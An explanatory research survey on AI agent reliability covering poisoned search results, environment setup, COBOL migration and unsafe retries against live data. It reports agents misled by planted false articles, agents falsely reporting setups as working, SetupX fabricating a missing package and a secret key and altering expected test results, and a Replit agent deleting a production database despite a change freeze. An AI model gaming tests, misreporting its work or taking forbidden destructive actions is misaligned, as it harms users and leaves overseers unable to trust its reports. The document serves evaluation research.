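*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) measured the effect of an unreliable source using four small, generated internets with 15,476 articles about invented people, products and events. The content was invented, so a model couldn't answer questions about it from memory, and the researchers knew which articles were true. In half of the runs, they added one false but plausible article at the top of the first search results.

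| Model | Correct without the false article | Correct with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The true articles were still available, and the agents could make up to 100 rounds of tool calls. But GPT-5 hardly searched any further, averaging 6.6 calls with the false article and 6.5 without it. The models also remained confident in their wrong answers. People using the same search tool answered 98% of questions correctly without the false article and 93% with it, although the sample was small and the researchers had told them that the world was artificial.

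Shah and Ozgur suspect that agents trust the top result too much, but they tested only that position. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that position made little difference, with agents adopting a false conclusion in 66.2% of reports when the misleading documents were at the front of the results and 64.5% when they were at the back. The studies may differ because of their models or tasks, but ranking doubtful pages lower is probably not enough to protect an agent.

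Zhu and colleagues tested two open-source research systems with three models each, as well as Gemini Deep Research. They created documents that supported a false conclusion and looked like research papers, news stories, blogs or posts. No report adopted the false conclusion without these documents, but an average of 54.7% of reports did with just one.

Five models, including the three in the open-source systems, checked every document beforehand, and the researchers kept only the documents that all five rejected as false. As in *BlindToChange*, the three models could find the problem when asked to check but often missed it during a longer task.

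Both experiments guaranteed that the false content appeared in the search results, so they measure what happens after an agent encounters such a page, not how often agents would encounter one on the open web.

A page can mislead an agent even if everything on it is true. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) describes a test that mixes accurate pages about similar but wrong subjects into Google's results. For example, a shop could publish a page for a product that meets most of a buyer's requirements but fails an essential one, and a filter for false claims would not remove the page.

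### What a fixed document collection removes

When an agent gives a wrong answer on the live web, it can be hard to tell whether the agent failed to find the right page or misunderstood it. BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions, tests agents on live-web questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Its scores depend on the search engine as well as the model. *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (2026) says that answers to live benchmarks can also leak online.

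In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) replaced the live web with 100,195 saved documents. They used o3 to find pages that supported each answer, and 14 students spent over 400 hours checking those pages. The team then added pages on related subjects as distractions. Every agent searches the same documents, so outages, bot defences and changed pages no longer affect the score.

The saved collection also leaves out some of the difficulty. BrowseComp-Plus dropped 137 questions because at least one of the cited pages couldn't be downloaded, and others because nobody could find enough evidence, which left only 830. The difference between an agent's scores on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus therefore doesn't measure the effect of the live web.

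Researchers can now change one part of the system at a time. Better search results alone raised the share of questions GPT-5 answered correctly from 55.9% with a keyword search to 70.1% with a search model that compares meanings. GPT-5 also made slightly fewer searches with that model.

The researchers could also give a model the supporting pages and check whether it still failed. Pham and colleagues did this for SealQA, with one helpful page per question.

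| Model and questions | Correct when searching | Correct when given the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1, BrowseComp-Plus, keyword search | 14.6% | 93.5% |
| GPT-4.1, BrowseComp-Plus, search by meaning | 35.4% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, BrowseComp-Plus, search by meaning | 10.4% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4.1, Seal-Hard, ChatGPT's search | 20.5% | 48.0% |

GPT-4.1's errors on BrowseComp-Plus came mostly from failing to find the evidence, which accounted for about 79 points of lost accuracy with keyword search. Mistakes in reading or reasoning accounted for only 6.5. On Seal-Hard, it lost about 28 points during the search and 52 after receiving the right page. A better search engine would therefore help much more on BrowseComp-Plus than on Seal-Hard.

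The search engine caused only some of the search failures. Qwen3-32B made fewer than one search per question on average, so it often didn't search at all. In most tests, the agents also saw only the first 512 tokens of each document, a few hundred words. Letting GPT-4.1 open whole documents raised its score from 35.4% to 43.6%.

A fixed collection also stops agents from finding the benchmark's own answers online. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, found that one agent's live searches returned the answers to nearly a quarter of the medical exam questions in MedMCQA. They estimate that such leaks raised scores by up to 4% across six benchmarks. A fixed collection can't help if the model learned the answers in training. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) plans to address this with yearly updates that remove questions most leading models can answer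 without searching and add new ones about recent events.

### Two pages about the same museum

Suppose the traveller plans to visit Normandy in May 2027. The agent finds a tourist guide, "updated 12 March 2027", that lists the Bayeux museum as open every day. It also finds a notice on the museum's own website, dated September 2025, that says the museum is closed until October 2027. (The closure is real, but the two pages are invented.)

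An agent that trusts the newest page will send the traveller to a closed museum. The guide's date shows only when someone last edited the page, perhaps to correct a restaurant's phone number. The agent would do better to check which period each claim covers. The museum's closure notice is older than the guide, but it covers May 2027.

The agent should also trace the claim to its primary source, which here is the museum, because the museum decides when it opens. This is more reliable than counting pages. Suppose the agent starts with no opinion, a tourist guide is right 80% of the time and the museum's notice 98% of the time. If each of three guides checked independently and lists the museum as open, the odds that it is open are

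$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.2}\right)^3 \times \frac{0.02}{0.98} = \frac{64}{49},$$

or about 57%. If two of the guides simply copied the third, they add no evidence. The odds fall to 4 to 49, or about 8%. An agent that counts copies as independent sources would get the wrong answer even if it knew exactly how reliable each source was.

An agent can't reliably trace a claim to its primary source if it can't open that source or gets an old copy. A harness can reduce the problem of old copies by showing the model when the service fetched each page, a time that Anthropic's fetch tool reports. The services that Chen, Canini and colleagues tested treated web addresses with different tags at the end as different pages, so adding a new tag should often force a fresh download.

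The agent should leave the museum out of the itinerary and explain in one sentence that the museum's website says it is closed, although a guide lists it as open. The traveller can then check. The agent should focus on disagreements that could change the user's decision, because reporting every small one would make the useful ones hard to notice.

If the agent can't find a reliable source, it should say so. It may also be able to avoid needing the answer, for example by suggesting a different museum that is definitely open. But agents can abstain too readily. In one *Synthetic Web* run, o1 reported that the data was incomplete although several articles contained the answer.

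Zhu and colleagues prompted an agent to treat claims as unverified until it had confirmed them, preferably with primary sources. They also had a second agent check the finished report claim by claim. Each method reduced the number of false conclusions, but some remained even when both were used. The researchers recommend checking evidence as it enters the agent's notes, before later steps build on it.

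More reasoning effort sometimes helps. It narrowed the gap in *BlindToChange*, where agents mostly failed because they hadn't looked. But on Seal-0, where the search results are poor, o3 showed no clear improvement, scoring 11.7% at low effort, 17.1% at medium and 14.4% at high.

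## Legacy code and software that is hard to build

A coding agent can check its work by running the program. Most benchmarks make this easy by supplying a container that people have already set up to run it. Without one, the agent first has to get the program running on a new machine. With an old business system, it may also have to work out what the program is supposed to do.

### What a prepared container spares the agent

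Before an agent can test a change to an unfamiliar program, it needs to find or install:

- The right language version. A program written for an old version of Python may fail on a new one.
- The dependencies. Each package may need other packages and accept only certain versions of them.
- System software. Compilers, databases and drivers for graphics processors (GPUs) usually come from outside the language's own package system.
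- The right commands. The agent has to learn how to start the program, how to run its tests, and which tests failed before it changed anything.

A mistake in one step can cause trouble in the next. *SETUPX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes how the setup agent Repo2Run handled FHEMPY, a Python extension for home automation. The project lists exact package versions, but installing them produced a conflict. The agent repeated similar commands, then gave up on the list and installed packages another way. This gave it different versions, which caused further errors.

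Benchmarks also tend to use popular projects, which are easier to build. Partly for this reason, *Build-Bench* (Zhang, Bajaj and colleagues, 2025) drew 385 C and C++ projects at random from GitHub. Graduate students tried to build each one, and only 148 made it into the benchmark. Some of the others were for a different operating system or contained nothing to build, but some lacked essential files or produced errors that nobody could fix. CompileAgent, an earlier agent, had built 89% of a set of well-known projects but built only about 50% of these 148, all of which people had built. Documentation was part of the difficulty, since 39 of the 136 projects with build instructions kept them outside the repository.

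### Environments that look ready but don't run

SetupX, a system built by Zhou, Ren and colleagues, reuses fixes that worked on other repositories. It takes a snapshot of the container before trying a fix, because a failed installation can leave conflicts that are hard to undo. SetupX produced a working environment for 92% of 100 Python repositories, compared with 73% for Claude Code, the best competitor. Without the stored fixes, SetupX reached 82%.

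All the systems in this comparison used the same model, Qwen3.5-plus, so the 73% measures Claude Code's harness, not a Claude model. Language models judged which environments worked. One looked for faults by importing packages, running tests and trying documented commands, and a second checked each reported fault. The SetupX team designed this procedure, and SetupX runs a similar check as it works, which may have given it an advantage.

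The judges' verdicts were much harsher than the usual signs of success. For environments built with a tool from EnvBench, an earlier benchmark, 90% of repositories passed a static check, which reads the code and looks for missing packages without running anything. Only 38% passed when the judge tested in the container whether the dependencies could be imported. (The 38% matches the tool's overall pass rate, so it may include other faults.)

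In *ResearchEnvBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap using programs instead of judges. Four agents set up 44 AI research repositories in containers that had GPUs but no machine-learning software. Hidden checks tested whether the installed software could detect the GPU and whether the repository's own training or inference program would run on it.

| Agent | GPU visible | Program runs on one GPU | Program runs on several GPUs | Capabilities falsely reported as working |
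| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex (GPT-5.1-Codex) | 79.5% | 44.2% | 34.4% | 4 |
| Claude Code (GLM-4.7) | 90.9% | 48.8% | 37.5% | 17 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.5) | 93.2% | 41.9% | 37.5% | 20 |
| NexAU (DeepSeek-V3.1-Nex-N1) | 93.2% | 48.8% | 34.4% | 14 |

The percentages exclude repositories that don't support the setting. Codex made fewer false claims mainly because it often left uncertain fields blank, which is more useful to a user than a wrong "ok".

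One of the repositories, Sapiens, shows how an environment can pass the first check and fail the second. Its training program uses a package called mmcv. Two agents each spent over 10 minutes building an environment of more than 11 gigabytes, in which Python could import mmcv and the GPU was visible. But the training program also needs a part of mmcv that has to be compiled for the exact versions of the GPU software in use, and neither agent had done that. Starting the training program would have immediately revealed the problem, which importing mmcv couldn't detect.

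Tests can also mislead an agent when some of them fail to load. Suppose a repository has 200 tests and 60 of them need a missing library. The test software may find only the other 140, all of which pass. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026) therefore establishes beforehand how many tests a correct setup should find, so that a faulty setup isn't graded on a smaller set.

### Stopping before the real test

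An agent that uses a weak check will also stop too early. In *DeployBench*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave agents 51 published research papers with their code and a new virtual machine for each. A hidden program then ran a short version of an experiment from the paper. For AdaLoRA, a method of training language models, for instance, it trained on 64 examples for three steps and checked that the expected files appeared. The researchers' own setup passed all 51 checks.

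GPT-5.3-Codex did best, passing 26 of the 51 tasks (51.0%), and DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 24. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 14, while Grok 4.20 passed only six and GPT-5.4 Mini four. Of the 181 failures, 102 happened because the agent ended the run itself, often after testing something easier than the paper's experiment. The prompt may have encouraged this, since it told agents to set up the software and "run a simple test". Better decisions about when to stop wouldn't be enough, because the other 79 failures had other causes and an agent that noticed its setup was broken would still have to fix it.

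Ten of the repositories dated from 2011–2018 and had not been updated since 2020. Across all five models, agents passed 20% of the runs on these and 31% of the runs on newer ones. Half of the old repositories needed repairs to work with current compilers and libraries, compared with 3 of the 41 newer ones. Ten repositories are too few to measure the effect of age precisely, but the pass rate was lower for the older ones, as one would expect.

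Agents can do better when they understand more clearly what a repository requires. *EnvAgent* (2026) describes a system that combines several agents with fixed tools for building and checking environments. It produced working environments for an average of 43.5 of 54 repositories, compared with 23.5 for agents such as Codex and Claude Code. A working environment can still lack functions that the repository needs, so the benchmark also includes 2,108 separate checks for those functions.

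A user can apply the same principle without a benchmark by asking the agent to run the actual job on a tiny input. If the user only asks it to "install this repository", the agent has to decide what counts as finished.

### When a dependency can't be obtained

Sometimes no correct setup is possible, for example because a package is on a company's private server. For *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) built four small repositories with this problem. The repositories' tests could pass only if the agent invented a replacement for the missing package or changed the tests. An honest agent would have to report that it couldn't finish.

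SetupX invented a replacement for the real package in all 16 runs that used its original prompt or a shortened one. Matter then added a rule against this to the prompt, but SetupX still did it in 15 of 24 runs. Both SetupX and Repo2Run marked most of these runs as successful, so a passing verdict from either doesn't prove that the real package is there.

Matter also altered four of the repositories from SetupX's benchmark. In three, SetupX found the removed component in a public source, as a good engineer would. In the fourth, the tests needed a secret key that wasn't available, so the agent made one up and changed the expected result to match.

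A direct rule worked much better when the agent also had a clear way to stop and report the problem. With both in place, neither of the two models tested in Matter's simple harness cheated in any of 16 runs. In SetupX and Repo2Run, the agents also needed a dedicated tool for reporting the problem, and Repo2Run needed a prompt that put less emphasis on passing tests. These small experiments come from a student project, but they suggest that an agent may invent a package partly because its harness gives it no acceptable way to fail.

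### Hidden breakage in dependency upgrades

A program that runs today can stop working when one of its dependencies changes. Many projects use bots to propose new versions of dependencies, but a bot usually can't adapt the rest of the code. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents can. Its benchmark, DepBench, contains 203 upgrades from real projects in five groups of programming languages. In one, a project used `glob.sync` to list files, but the new version of the glob package required `globSync`.

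Each task comes from a bot's proposed upgrade that a person had to repair before the project accepted it. The researchers separated the new version numbers, the person's repair and the changed tests, then ran the program with four combinations of these changes to check that the upgrade had caused the failure.

| What they ran | Required result | What this establishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original program | Pass | It worked before the upgrade |
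| New dependency and changed tests | Fail | The upgrade requires a repair |
| New dependency, repair and changed tests | Pass | The repair is sufficient |
| Old dependency, repair and changed tests | Fail | An agent can't pass without upgrading |

The agent received the original program in a working container and an instruction to upgrade, but not the repair or the changed tests. It had an hour to finish.

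| Model | Copilot CLI | Codex | Claude Code | OpenCode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.3% | 48.8% | 34.5% | 39.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3% | Not tested | 41.4% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28.1% | Not tested | 28.1% | 26.1% |

Sixty-five of the tasks were not solved by any combination of model and harness. With GPT-5.5, changing only the harness altered the success rate by up to 15 percentage points. The tasks leave out routine upgrades that a bot can complete by itself, so agents would fail a smaller share of all upgrades than of these tasks.

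The researchers used language models to label what went wrong in the 1,262 failed runs. The most common problem was an incomplete migration (36.5%), where the agent updated some of the affected code and missed the rest. In 31.5% of the failed runs, the new code ran but behaved incorrectly, and in 28.6% the agent misdiagnosed the problem. A run could have several labels. The two labelling models agreed only moderately, so the exact shares are uncertain.

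One of the main examples of an incomplete migration is debatable. A package for using GitLab changed its ID numbers from one integer type to a larger one, `int64`. Two agents updated part of the program but converted the IDs back to the old type in a helper function, and they failed the hidden test because it required `int64` there too. However, the package's migration guide allows either approach. The agents' repair didn't match the developer's, but it's not clear that a user would have noticed any difference.

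The second example is more convincing. In version 3.8.0 of the database software TinkerPop, adding one to the largest number that fits in a 64-bit integer produces an error. Two agents added code to keep the old behaviour, although the hidden test required the new error. Keeping the old behaviour would often be right in a legacy system, where the usual aim is to replace the software without changing its results. The code alone may not show an agent whether the user wants the old behaviour or the new one.

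Luo, He and colleagues then told agents to read the migration guide, search the whole repository for affected code, and test the result. These instructions raised the success rate of GPT-5.5 from 49.3% to 56.7% in Copilot CLI and from 48.8% to 51.7% in Codex. The second gain is only six tasks and could easily be due to chance.

### Rules that exist only in the program's behaviour

A legacy system is old software that an organisation still depends on but finds hard to change. Much of it is written in COBOL, a language from around 1960 that many banks, insurers and governments still run on mainframes (large central computers). A team replacing a legacy system may have none of the things DepBench's agents had: a recent program, a working container and tests that had kept up with the code.

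The written specification for legacy code is often missing or out of date. *Spec2COBOLRot* (2026), which generates deliberately degraded COBOL for testing, describes how code and specifications diverge until the codebase is large and hard to understand. A programmer may have added an exception for one customer in 1994 without writing down the reason. The only record of the rule is then how the program handles that customer's account.

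Legacy code may also have few tests. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration*, by Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues at American Express (2026), says that the available data often covers only a limited number of real situations. An agent can write new tests, but if it derives the expected results from its own reading of the code, the tests will repeat any mistake in that reading.

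Some of the code may be dead, meaning that no input can reach it any more. Deleting dead code makes the system easier to replace, but it is hard to distinguish from code that runs once a year. In the largest program that Ferenczi and colleagues studied, their tests never reached 7 of the 142 paragraphs (COBOL's term for named blocks of code). They inspected these paragraphs and found that they ran only after an exact sequence of results from files and databases. An agent that assumed code was dead because no test reached it could have deleted working rules.

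People can also come to rely on old behaviour that a system's designers didn't intend. Ferenczi and colleagues call these cases "broken-as-usual". Suppose a program charges a late fee one day later than the contract specifies, and the call centre has told customers for 20 years that they have an extra day. An agent that corrects the error will cause complaints.

Finally, the agent may not have the mainframe or its tools. A COBOL program typically reads shared definitions from files called copybooks and calls databases, message queues and other programs that exist only inside the company. To train the model in *COBOL-Coder*, Dau, Tan and colleagues (2026) collected 40,829 COBOL files from GitHub. Many wouldn't compile because of missing copybooks, old dialects and similar problems. The researchers gave GPT-4o up to three attempts to repair each broken file, after which 31,492 compiled. That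 was enough for training, but in a real migration a guessed copybook could be as harmful as an invented package. If it gives a field the wrong length, the program may compile and then misread every customer record.

### Running the old and new programs side by side

Without a reliable specification, a team can test the new program by checking that it gives the same results as the old one. Ferenczi and colleagues did this for three COBOL programs they had converted to Java.

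They first made the COBOL program run on ordinary computers. Calls to mainframe services went to stand-ins that returned prepared replies, with databases such as PostgreSQL in place of the company's own. They then ran the COBOL and Java versions with the same inputs and the same prepared replies, and compared:

- which paragraphs each version entered
- which outside operations it carried out, such as reading a file, and in what order
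- the values it held at the end.

Comparing only the final values could miss a payment that the new program sends twice, because both versions might end with the same balance. The team ignored differences in spacing and in each language's internal bookkeeping, since these would produce false alarms.

Six search methods chose inputs and prepared replies to reach as many branches of the program as possible. When they stopped finding new branches, an AI agent proposed a change to open a blocked path, such as forcing a particular value. The team's software made the same change in the original and Java versions, and kept it only if it reached new code and the results still matched. An ordinary program, not a language model, converted the code to Java, but the agent could repair that program when the results differed.

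The largest program had 4,114 lines. The inputs alone reached 110 of its 142 paragraphs, and the forced paths added 25. Altogether, the tests covered 397 of its 432 branches (91.9%). On the two smaller programs, both public demonstrations, they covered 96.8% and 74.0%.

The Java version of the largest program eventually matched the COBOL version in all 166 tests. This shows that the procedure can find and remove differences in the parts of a program it reaches. It does not measure how accurately agents convert COBOL, because the team fixed differences as they appeared and accepted only matching tests.

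The comparison can also miss errors in the stand-ins. For example, IBM mainframes normally sort letters before digits, while most other computers sort digits first. If the stand-in database returns records in the wrong order, both programs receive the same wrong list and their outputs still match. The mistake may appear only when the Java version runs on real data.

### A missing word in a COBOL program

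Suppose a bank adds monthly interest of 1.25% to each account, and its COBOL program contains these lines:

```
01  WS-INTEREST    PIC S9(7)V99.

COMPUTE WS-INTEREST = WS-BALANCE * WS-RATE
```

The first line defines a signed number with up to seven digits before the decimal point and two after it. The second calculates the interest. In COBOL, the optional word `ROUNDED` rounds a result to the nearest value that fits. This program doesn't use it, so COBOL cuts off everything after the second decimal place. The code has no comment explaining whether the programmer intended this or forgot the word.

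An agent that converts the program to Java has to choose a rounding method explicitly. The table compares the old result with three plausible choices. "Half up" rounds an exact half away from zero, "half even" rounds it to the nearest even digit, and "floor" always rounds down, which makes a negative number more negative.

| Balance | Exact interest | COBOL program | Half up | Half even | Floor |
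| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,240.00 | 15.500 | 15.50 | 15.50 | 15.50 | 15.50 |
| 1,234.00 | 15.425 | 15.42 | 15.43 | 15.42 | 15.42 |
| 1,238.00 | 15.475 | 15.47 | 15.48 | 15.48 | 15.47 |
| −1,234.00 | −15.425 | −15.42 | −15.43 | −15.42 | −15.43 |

All three would pass a test with a balance of 1,240.00. Half up fails in the second row and half even fails in the third. Floor matches the old program on every positive balance and fails only on the overdrawn account. Java also has a method that cuts off digits as the COBOL program does, and it matches in every row.

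If a bank has 2 million accounts with positive balances and the discarded fractions of a cent are evenly spread, switching from truncation to rounding half up adds about half a cent per account each month, or $10,000 in total. The new totals would also no longer match the ledger, even though each customer's statement would look right.

Half up is easy to detect, because it changes about half of all amounts. Floor is harder. If one account in 1,000 is overdrawn and a tester picks 166 accounts at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one overdrawn account is

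$$1 - 0.999^{166} \approx 15\%.$$

A tester should therefore choose inputs deliberately, including negative amounts, exact halves, zero and the largest value that fits. Ferenczi and colleagues warn that their comparison doesn't directly check for differences in rounding methods. It would detect a wrong cent in a final value only if one of the tests produced it.

Even a perfect match shows only that the new program behaves like the old one. If the bank's contracts require normal rounding, the Java version will violate them just as the COBOL version did. Someone at the bank has to decide whether to keep the rule, and that's easier after the migration, when any difference in the results can come only from changing the rule.

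### How little evidence there is on legacy code

Researchers can rarely study production COBOL because companies keep it private, so most published scores come from short exercises. Dau, Tan and colleagues tested models on COBOLEval, a COBOL version of HumanEval, the well-known set of small programming problems. GPT-4o solved 16.4% at the first attempt, and their own model, trained on COBOL, solved 49.3%.

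They also built a translation test from the same kind of problem. Their model translated 83.9% of programs correctly from COBOL to Java but only 34.9% from Java to COBOL. Companies that want to leave the mainframe need COBOL to Java, the easier direction. But the test programs have clear descriptions, complete tests and no history of exceptions, so the 83.9% is weak evidence of how a model would handle a bank's interest program. GPT-4o is also too old to represent current models.

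*Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (Alves, Politowski and Montandon, 2026) provides a rare result on private business software, although not in COBOL. Claude Code had one attempt at moving each of 12 features of a company's business management system from Visual Basic 6, a discontinued Microsoft language, to C#. The new versions were on average 70% equivalent to the old ones, with 92% for simple features and 47% for complex ones. This fits the idea that agents have more trouble when a feature contains more rules, but 12 features from one company are too few to tell how well the result generalises.

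The only private legacy code in these studies is Alves and colleagues' 12 features and Ferenczi and colleagues' one internal program. Neither study measures how often an agent working alone would replace a whole system without breaking something. The failure rates from SetupX, DeployBench and DepBench can't substitute for that measurement, because they come from public software that people had already managed to run or repair.

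### METR's trials with experienced developers

Reports on AI and old codebases sometimes cite METR's 2025 trial, in which AI tools made experienced developers slower. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the study's abstract. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

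Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers' estimates of AI's effect on their speed were unreliable, which is a good reason to distrust surveys on the subject.

METR (2026) reported on a second trial that began in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial were 18% faster with AI, but the interval ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new developers were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower.

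METR considers these figures a poor guide to the true effect and thinks the real speedup is probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

The 2025 result is therefore out of date as a general claim that AI slows down experienced developers. It's also weak evidence about legacy systems, because the projects were mature but still maintained, and the developers knew them well. A bank may have no one left who understands its COBOL system. AI could be more useful there, because it can explain code that nobody on the team has read, or less useful, because nobody can tell whether the explanation is right. The trials also measured how long people took with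 an AI tool available, not whether an agent could do the work alone.

The new recruits in the second trial worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones, and their measured speedup was smaller than the other group's. If mature code were the main obstacle for AI, we would expect their speedup to be larger. But the two groups also differed in other ways, and their intervals overlap heavily, so the comparison can't show whether mature code is the main obstacle.

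## Live data and actions that cannot be undone

An agent's changes to a live database stay in place and other people begin to rely on them, whereas an agent that breaks a program in a container can start again from a saved copy. Even ClawBench, which uses live websites, blocks the request that would place an order, so its agents never have to deal with an order that has gone through.

### What a reset hides

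Suppose a shop asks an agent to reduce the prices of 40 products by 10%, and the run crashes after 25. A tester would restore the original prices before the next run, but in the live shop those 25 products stay reduced. If the agent then repeats the instruction, it reduces their prices a second time, and a $100 lamp costs $81 instead of $90.

An instruction to set the lamp's price to $90 would have been safe to repeat because it is idempotent, meaning it has the same effect whether the agent sends it once or several times. Each repeat of a 10% reduction lowers the price further.

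Resetting the data between test runs also hides errors that build up. An agent that leaves one wrong record in 1% of its runs scores 99% if every run starts with clean data. After 1,000 runs on a live database, it will have left about 10 wrong records, which later runs may rely on. Most tests also leave out colleagues editing the same records while the agent works.

### Paying twice for one dishwasher

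Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy a $400 dishwasher through a shop's API.

1. The agent sends the order and the payment details.
2. The server charges the card $400 and saves order 5001.
3. The connection drops before the reply arrives, so the agent sees only a timeout.
4. The agent sends the same order again.
5. The server treats it as a new order, charges another $400 and saves order 5002.
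6. The agent receives a confirmation and tells the customer that it has bought the dishwasher.

The agent could have prevented this by checking the customer's order list before step 4. It would have found order 5001 and stopped. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) reports that duplicates fell significantly in every setting tested when software made this kind of check before allowing a retry.

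An idempotency key prevents the second charge even if the agent doesn't check. It is a unique label, such as `dishwasher-7f3a`, that the agent or harness sends with the order and every retry. When the server receives a key it has already handled, it returns the original result instead of charging the card again. This only works if the service supports keys, as the payment company Stripe does.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on simulated services for payments, email, social media posts and similar jobs. The software recorded every action that took effect, so a double charge counted as a duplicate even if it was later refunded. Only payments and one social network accepted idempotency keys in the standard version, but another version accepted them for every action that was unsafe to repeat. The table shows how often four of the models, including Claude Opus 5.5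 and GPT-6 Sol, caused a duplicate.

| What happened to the request | Standard services | Keys accepted everywhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It succeeded, but the reply was lost | 9% | 4% |
| It succeeded, but the server reported an error | 21% | 6% |
| Half of a batch succeeded before a timeout | 25% | 0% |
| It was still in progress when the agent saw a timeout | 61% | 9% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 7% |

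The six strongest of the nine models caused duplicates in only 0.5% of runs with a lost reply, because they usually checked before retrying. They checked partly because a sentence in the instructions required every action to happen exactly once. When Li removed that sentence, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% in the cases that a check could resolve, mostly because of the weaker models.

The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, so a customer might not find out about the second dishwasher until it arrived.

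### When the order list is still empty

Checking the order list doesn't prevent a duplicate if the server is still processing the first order. The agent finds no order and sends another, and both go through. The six strongest models placed duplicate orders in 56% of these runs.

Li proves that checking alone can't solve this problem. The agent sees a timeout and an empty list whether the first order never reached the server or is still on its way. If the order never arrived, the agent has to send it again to finish the task. But it will then also resend an order that is merely slow, and the customer will pay twice.

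The agent can avoid this if it knows the longest possible delay. If every order finishes within a time $\Delta$ of being sent, and appears in the list within a further time $\lambda$, the agent can safely check after

$$\Delta + \lambda.$$

When the delay was always 90 seconds, software that waited at least two minutes before checking completed 99% of tasks without a duplicate. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, software that waited an hour completed only 84% this way, and the average run took 50 minutes. When keys were accepted everywhere, agents reached 92% in about one minute. Li chose the range of delays, so waiting could work better on a service that responds faster.

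The strongest models caused fewer duplicates on a service where they had no way to check (13%) than on services where they could (about 30%). When they couldn't check, they usually asked a human operator, whereas an empty list from a check gave them false confidence. The simulated operator always knew the answer, but a real one might not.

A key also fails if the agent leaves it out of the first attempt or changes it for the retry. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) found that a misleading label can cause a model to choose the wrong key. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in 39 of 40 decisions when another key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra always reused the correct key.

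It is therefore safer for the harness to create and store the key. The harness should not automatically retry a write request that has no key. In Li's tests, automatic retries reduced the share of tasks completed without a duplicate from 72% to 50%.

### Overwriting a colleague's edit

An agent can also damage data with a single successful request. Suppose it reads a customer's record to update the phone number. A minute later, a colleague enters the customer's new address. The agent then saves the whole record with the new phone number and the old address, so the next delivery goes to the old address. The agent has relied on a stale read, which is data that changed after the agent read it.

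Agents are more exposed to this than ordinary programs because they take longer between reading and writing. If other people edit a record at random times, at an average rate $r$, the chance of at least one edit during a time $t$ is

$$P = 1 - e^{-rt}.$$

If colleagues edit a record once every two hours on average and the agent takes 10 minutes, the chance that someone edits the record while the agent is working is 8%. For a script that takes a tenth of a second, the chance is about 1 in 72,000.

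The standard protection is a version check. The record has a version number, say 17, which rises to 18 when the colleague saves the address. The agent asks the server to save its change only if the version is still 17, so the server rejects the change. The agent can then read the record again and change only the phone number. Web requests can carry this condition in the `If-Match` header, and many databases have an equivalent.

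The server has to check and save in one step. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested software that checks first and saves separately. When they forced a change between the two steps, 45.5% of attempts produced an unsafe write, the same as with no check. When changes came at random times, at most 0.2% did, because the gap between the steps was so short.

A version check can also block safe writes. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, an agent wants to publish a validated dataset. Publishing becomes unsafe if the dataset later fails validation, but remains safe after a routine update to an audit field. Both events raise the version number. Across the planned tests, the version check allowed no unsafe writes but blocked the agent in 80% of cases where the change was harmless. The 80% figure depends on the mix of changes the researchers chose.

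A more precise check tests the facts that matter, such as whether the data is still valid and unpublished. It made neither kind of mistake in the planned tests, but it missed all five extra hazards that its rules didn't cover, while the version check caught three. In one of the five, a new job began using a file just before the agent deleted it.

The harness should record the version number itself. When Zheng and colleagues relied on the number the model supplied, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because small models sometimes gave a wrong number that happened to match the new version.

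The agent also needs to know why the server rejected its request. When it learned only that the version had changed, and might still see old data, it repeated the same unsafe action in 48.2% of cases. Naming the failed condition and giving its current value reduced this to 1.6%. The models tested were small, so current frontier models may respond better.

Another option is to lock the record so nobody else can edit it while the agent works. *Position: Multi-Agent Systems Should Prioritize Concurrency Control* (2026) points out that database transactions take microseconds but a model's response takes seconds to minutes, so a lock can keep others waiting too long. Rejecting the agent's work at the end because of a conflict wastes the computation that produced it. *CoAgent* (2026) instead describes a method that repairs the affected part of the work.

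### Agents that deleted production data

In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database during a test by the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who had ordered a freeze on all changes, according to Fortune (2025). The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent in development had deleted production data, meaning data in actual use, and called this unacceptable. In posts quoted by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that Replit had told him a rollback could not restore the data, but that the rollback then worked. Rollbacks do cover database changes, according to documentation quoted by The Stack.

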